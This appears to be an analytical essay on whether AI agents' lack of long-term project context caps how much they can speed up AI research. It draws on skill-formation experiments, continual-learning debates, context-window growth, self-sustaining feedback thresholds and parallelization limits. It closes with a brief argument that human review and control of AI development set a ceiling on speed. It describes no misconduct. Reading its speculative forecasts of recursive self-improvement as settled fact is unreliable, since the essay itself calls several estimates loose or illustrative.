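The best evidence on newcomers is a randomized experiment on how well people learn a new tool with AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short programming tasks, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

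Developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The difference in scores was statistically significant. The AI group also finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not significant. The largest gap in scores was on debugging questions, probably because the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own.

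How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a little, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
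| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones may have asked better questions and learned more. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, which require less thought from the user than a chat assistant does. But the quiz came immediately after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap would last.

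*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025, and 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site. A pattern of practice associated with AI use was correlated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those linked to the rosters of two elite programming contests, who may use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it. Since AI companies hire selectively, their recruits may resemble the elite group more than the average user. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale, partly because existing data track how people use their skills much better than how they acquire them.

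Learning from colleagues may also decline. In Anthropic's survey, one employee estimated that 80% to 90% of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer regretted that junior staff came to them less often, but thought the juniors got better answers and learned faster. Experience still mattered for judging Claude's proposals. A security engineer described one that was clever in a dangerous way, the sort of thing a very talented junior might suggest.

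How soon this affects the speedup depends on whether people are new to the field or only to a project. For people new to the field, it will probably take years, since a company that replaces 15% of its researchers annually would still have about three fifths of the original group after three years. If the company also grew by half each year, the original group would make up three fifths of its researchers after about ten months. But experienced researchers become newcomers whenever they start a project. The researcher in the example spent four months training models and reading failures before asking for the ablation. If agents do that work from the first day of the next project, the researcher may never learn which baseline is fair. The speedup could therefore shrink within months, about as soon as it would from outdated knowledge.

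### Explanations, built-in checks and the comparison with managers

Agents can restore some of the lost knowledge. They can explain code, summarise a month of training runs and answer questions about a company's systems. At OpenAI, they have already replaced some of the help researchers got from office hours. Owen's interviewees had weaker tools in 2024, when one complained that AI was worse than a human engineer at explaining its code and understanding the original intentions.

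Whether people learn from the explanations is less certain. The developers who asked for them in Shen and Tamkin's experiment scored well, but in the tic-tac-toe study, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code had the lowest average comprehension of any prompting-style group, at 64%, despite slightly higher scores on a test of background knowledge. Both comparisons involve too few people to settle the question, and students who felt lost may have been the ones who asked. *Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes agents that explain relevant ideas to developers as they work, without interrupting them, so that learning doesn't depend on them remembering to ask.

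A researcher can also put knowledge into the software. A launch script could block comparisons between runs trained on different data mixes, and the check would keep working after the researcher had forgotten why it was there. Such checks cover only problems that someone has already recognised. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (2026) concludes that developers can sustain the speed of agents if they build their judgment into the software's architecture and automated controls. It is a case study of a single person, one of its own authors, who reported physical strain and neglected relationships from long sessions with agents.

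The strongest reason for optimism is that managers have long directed work they don't do themselves. A research lead can choose good projects and notice a suspicious result without writing any of the code. One of Owen's interviewees said that people in AI who don't do engineering are almost always managing people who do, and several Anthropic engineers already described themselves as managers of agents.

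The comparison with research leads holds fairly well for general skill. Many leads did the work themselves for years before they managed it, and they seem to keep enough judgment to be useful. This is less reassuring about newcomers, who would start out as managers without those years of experience.

Managers can rely on their staff to remember a project's context. If a lead asks in June why the team deletes the whole module, the engineer who found the problem in February can explain. When agents replace that engineer, the researcher directing them may be the only person who could know. Agents leave more detailed records than most people, since their software can save every command and message, but someone still has to find the right entry among months of logs and recognise that it matters to the current task.

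## Whether the limit is lasting or temporary

If the researcher directing the agents is the only person who knows why a project developed as it did, the agents depend on how quickly that person can pass the knowledge on. The argument for a lasting ceiling on the speed of AI research has four steps:

1. Agents can't acquire long-term project context, however good they become at short tasks.
2. People therefore have to supply it.
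3. People have a fixed amount of attention to give.
4. The speedup therefore has a ceiling.

The rest of the argument depends on the claim that agents can't acquire project context, and this claim is harder to test than the other steps.

### How much the ceiling holds back

Even if every step of the argument is right, the ceiling limits only the rate of progress. A laboratory that can never work at more than twice its old pace can still do ten years' work in five. The ceiling can also rise while the barrier remains, because the ceiling depends on how much time people spend on each job.

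Each person's working hours are fixed, but companies can hire. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Hiring lets a company run more projects at once, but it speeds up a single project much less, because the people who know the project have to stop and teach each new colleague.

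OpenAI's agents already answer many questions about the company's systems, so people aren't the only source of context. Teams can make more context available by recording meetings and writing down the reasons for their decisions.

Easier briefing alone would raise the ceiling only a little, however. The researcher who runs four ablations a week spends an hour on each and 16 hours on reading, meeting and deciding. If agents learned to find the fair baseline by themselves, and each ablation then took the researcher half an hour, the week's work would take 18 hours instead of 20 and uplift would rise from 2 to 2.2. If the ablations took none of the researcher's time, uplift would still be only 2.5. Some of the other 16 hours also go to sharing context, since that is one purpose of meetings, but deciding what to do next takes judgment too.

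### Learning on the job

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a well-known case that the barrier is real. AI companies buy practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this would be pointless if AI models were about to learn on the job as people do, and he infers that the companies don't expect that soon.

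Patel gives the example of a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that image classification was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel answers that it isn't worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task. A person learns such tasks from experience and a few corrections, and does a hundred of them a day.

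Companies may train skills in advance simply because training them once is cheaper than training them separately for every customer. Patel accepts this explanation for common tools such as browsers, but not for knowledge specific to one company. The ablation supports his view, since no general practice environment would teach an agent that the folder called "baseline" holds the wrong run.

Patel expected companies to release something they would call continual learning in 2026, but he expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years. He compared this progress to that of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context window. GPT-3 showed that in-context learning could be powerful, and developers have been improving it ever since. If he is right, the limit will ease gradually.

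The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”*, compares an agent that relies on notes to an office that gets a different temporary worker every week, with each worker leaving notes for the next. This arrangement would be fine for a pharmacist but would have failed in Lee's 2010 internship at Google, where he needed weeks of reading before he could write the few lines of code that added a column to a database.

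Lee concedes that an agent could do that reading far faster, but he is more worried about implicit knowledge, the hunches and half-formed theories that people have but can't put into words. An agent passes on only what it writes to its files, so any hunch it forms during a job disappears at the handover. In the ablation example, the researcher's sense of how much runs vary could survive, because an agent can calculate the spread of thirty runs and write it down. The suspicion that longer training explains the whole gain probably began as a hunch, and an agent might never have recorded it.

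Some researchers add that imitating people can't teach a language model to learn continually. A model learns to predict what people write, but what someone writes in the fourth month of a project reflects how their brain has changed since the first. The model would have to reproduce the effects of those changes while its own weights stayed fixed.

In one thought experiment, developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training text, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window and give it problems that go beyond them. Sceptics predict that the model would fail. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, and a model has a fixed number of layers in which to work through such a chain of ideas before it produces the next token. It then starts again with the same weights.

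Optimists reply that the model could explain matrices in its own words and reread the explanation when it gets to eigenvectors, which would spread the chain over many tokens. Trial-and-error training could reward it for writing explanations it can use. The disagreement is hard to settle because, as far as both sides know, nobody has run the experiment.

Most project context is much easier for a model than the thought experiment, though. The facts missing from the ablation request involve data mixes, learning rates and directories, all of which a model already understands. The imitation argument matters more for research that needs a new concept, and it doesn't apply to methods that update a model's weights from its own work.

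### Ways for agents to gain context

The human share can shrink even if nobody solves continual learning, most directly through longer context windows. Epoch AI estimates that a million tokens hold about half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, at two frames a second and 250 tokens a frame. Ten million tokens hold about six hours. Text is far more compact. Epoch AI assumes roughly 100,000 tokens for everything a person reads and thinks at work in a day, so the researcher's four months on the project would take about 12 million.

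The weakest point of this approach is that models can become incoherent well before the window is full. In a test where they ran a simulated vending machine, they sometimes went off track and lost large sums. Long contexts are also expensive, and Google held back a 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because of the cost. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was a leading model, Epoch AI estimated that context windows were growing thirtyfold a year. But Lee wrote in 2026 that leading models had been stuck at around a million tokens for a couple of years.

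Good notes take up much less room. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes that an agent write short memories and long documentation after each job. Every later agent keeps the memories in its context window and searches the documentation when needed. Suppose a job needs half of a million-token window and adds 1,000 tokens of memories. At ten jobs a day, the memories fill the other half in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model that can rewrite them more compactly.

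The essay's author made up these numbers for illustration, and concedes that current models aren't very good at writing notes or using them. To write good notes, a model has to work out what a fresh copy of itself won't know, and which of those facts will matter. Developers could train this skill by scoring each model on how well a fresh copy performs with its notes. Even well-written notes would leave out the hunches Lee describes.

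Developers can also train a model on their own code, tools and records, so that each agent starts with much of what a long-serving employee knows about the company. The brief then has to cover only the current project, and a week of work might fit in an ordinary context window. At ten tokens a line, an agent that writes 20,000 lines in a week, including revisions and commands, produces 200,000 tokens, and it may read about as much. The main weakness is that the training goes out of date. A model trained in March won't reflect a change the team made to its data mix in April, and a month of one team's work is very little data to train on.

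In one online exchange, an optimist about AI progress suggested that a model trained in this way might speed up research a great deal. A veteran software developer replied that they would be overwhelmed by creating tasks and judging results, and that no team with them as sole technical lead had been more than about five times as productive as they were alone. The optimist answered that, unlike a junior colleague, an agent needs teaching only once and can then be copied. Copying would let one briefing serve many jobs, but someone would still have to check each result.

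### How a speedup affects its own limit

Work on memory and learning is AI research, so a laboratory that uses agents also speeds up its search for a way past the limit. Suppose the search would take four years at the old pace. If agents double the speed of all the work, it takes two years. If they make only half of the work four times as fast, it takes two and a half years, two of them for the unchanged half.

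| How agents affect the work | Time to remove the barrier |
|---|---|
| No effect | 4 years |
| All of it goes twice as fast | 2 years |
| Half of it goes four times as fast | 2.5 years |
| All of it goes twice as fast now, and the speedup grows steadily to three after a year and four after two | About 1.5 years |

A ceiling on the speedup doesn't prevent this. A laboratory limited to 2.2 times its old pace would still finish in 1.8 years. A missing-context ceiling would last only if the barrier were impossible to remove, or if removing it depended on something that agents can't speed up.

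A new idea might be one such thing. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that AI will probably need new paradigms to learn efficiently from limited data. If researchers find ideas by trying many things, agents that run twice as many experiments could halve the expected wait for one. If the idea has to come from a few people thinking hard, it could take the full four years, or longer if those people spend their time reviewing agents' work.

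If the barrier depends on computing power, the speed of chip production matters more. Suppose agents could handle months of context with ten times as much computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in computing capacity of about 3.3-fold a year, so a tenfold increase would take about 1.9 years. Faster research helps by reducing the amount of computing needed. If better algorithms cut that amount to a third each year, the wait falls to about a year. Doubling the pace of algorithmic improvement shortens it to about eight months.

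The doubling METR measured at Anthropic was for well-specified tasks and may not apply to research on continual learning, which is as open-ended as the shadow evaluations. Tests of long-term memory are also slow. Epoch AI quotes the AI researcher Noam Brown, who calls the time it takes to run such experiments the strongest case for long timelines. An agent that works ten times as fast as a person could finish a four-month project in 12 days, but only if it never has to wait for a training run.

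A commenter on Patel's December essay applied the feedback argument to Patel's forecast. In *AI 2027*, companies first find ways to update their models more often, such as monthly or weekly. Partway through 2027, with agents speeding up the research, they develop a more human-like way of learning. The commenter still expects something like this, but later. They suggest that if 5 to 15 years of work remain a few years from now, agents that do nearly all the coding and help interpret experiments could shorten that to one to three years.

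That implies a speedup of about five. At the twofold speedup METR measured, the same work would take between two and a half and seven and a half years. The commenter does answer one of Patel's objections, though. Patel found it very implausible that agents without a child's ability to learn would discover how to learn, but the agents only have to speed up the people looking for the answer.

Patel has since shortened his forecast. Early in 2026 he would probably have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

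Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes Patel's main reason, that AI research resembles mathematics. Models improved quickly at mathematics because they could practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers. Patel estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, by working ten times as fast and never taking time off.

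In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still thinks that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work. His two positions are consistent if AI research requires less learning on the job than most office work does. This seems plausible for making a training run cheaper, because the cost is easy to measure. It is less plausible for the ablation, because the fairness of the comparison is harder to check than the score. The 50-fold figure also applies only to agents that never have to wait for a person.

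### Whether the feedback sustains itself

If faster progress produces better models, and those models speed up progress again, the process might continue without help. Cunningham and colleagues calculate when it would. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up while staff, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. Full automation doesn't guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than the models' ability to find them.

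In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI raises research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

(efficiency gained per unit of research effort) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

where efficiency means how little computing a developer needs to train a model of a given ability, and each term compares percentage changes. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so 1% more effort eventually brings 1% more efficiency. That 1% raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points. To close the loop, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by 1%, which works out at about 15% per point.

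The actual figure is probably lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift in the survey for Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, but Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is too high. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5-fold would give about 6%.

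At 9%, each 1% gain in efficiency leads to roughly another 0.6%, which leads to another 0.3%, and so on, for a total of between 2% and 2.5%. So as long as staff and computing keep growing, feedback can make research considerably faster even if it doesn't sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, computing and data as possible bottlenecks if AI can help with only some parts of research. While people still have to brief agents and check their work, each gain in AI capability adds less to research effort than it otherwise would.

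The estimate can change substantially with its inputs. One study they cite puts efficiency growth across the whole training process at tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would already exceed it. But research effort may also have grown much faster recently, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months.

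The 9% may be rising too. A twelvefold uplift over the same 16 points would just reach the original threshold. Staff at Anthropic reported an uplift of about that size in October, but METR gives the figure little weight, and the model the staff were using was probably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

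The loop might also pass the threshold only temporarily. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in training, and AI improves only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute at all, efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI is likely to help most with work that is easy to check. Work that depends on unwritten project context would then make up a growing share of what remains.

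In September, Naam estimated in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' central numbers, it would have to be less than twice as strong. According to Noahpinion's summary, Naam also argued that AI progress hadn't yet accelerated, a claim that METR's November findings at Anthropic have since weakened. Noahpinion also describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last.

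### Limits that would remain without people

Suppose agents could learn a project for themselves and a laboratory could run a million of them. Forecasts of explosive progress often assume that doubling the number of researchers at least doubles the number of discoveries. Naam cites a 2026 model in which doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

If output instead grew as the number of agents to the power of 0.5, doubling output would take four times as many agents. It would take 32 times as many with an exponent of 0.2, and 1,024 times as many with 0.1. Naam interprets the clearest experiments with large teams as showing even weaker growth, with each tenfold increase in agents adding the same fixed gain or less on harder problems.

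He also points out that OpenAI's researchers each ran only 1.6 times as many experiments even though their token use rose 124-fold. Those agents still worked for people, so the gap doesn't show that parallel agents are ineffective. A shortage of human attention or of computers could also explain it.

Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* why adding researchers might bring diminishing returns even if they are all excellent. A robot factory wouldn't double its productivity in ten minutes however many of today's engineers it brought in, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before they can build on it. AI research also has steps that can't overlap, since each part of a training run depends on the one before. A million researchers would have to avoid repeating one another's work and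 combine what they find.

Trammell therefore adds a factor to the usual growth models, the technology for dividing up research and combining the results. If it improves as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual forecasts stand. If it improves more slowly than that, but still faster than the technology the researchers are working on, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. He says that researchers have barely studied which case applies. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period.

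Trammell expects automated researchers to have a large advantage with project context. New agents can start with the same weights and context as existing ones, so they need no introduction to the project. Once one agent had learned what the ablation researcher knows, every copy would know it, and the limit on passing on context could disappear quite suddenly. He calls this a one-time jump, after which coordination and the time experiments take would still hold agents back.

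*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion based on how long each round of the feedback loop takes. Progress can approach infinity in a finite time only if the time per round falls rapidly towards zero. This couldn't happen if every new model needed a month of training, though progress could still be very fast.

People might also stay involved by choice. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI but speaks only for himself, supports using AI to speed up AI research, but also supports laws and norms that keep people in practical control of how AI companies develop their models. Control takes time, because someone has to understand a result before approving it. If this review took 5% of the time the project used to take, the project could go at most 20 times as fast, even if the agents knew it perfectly.
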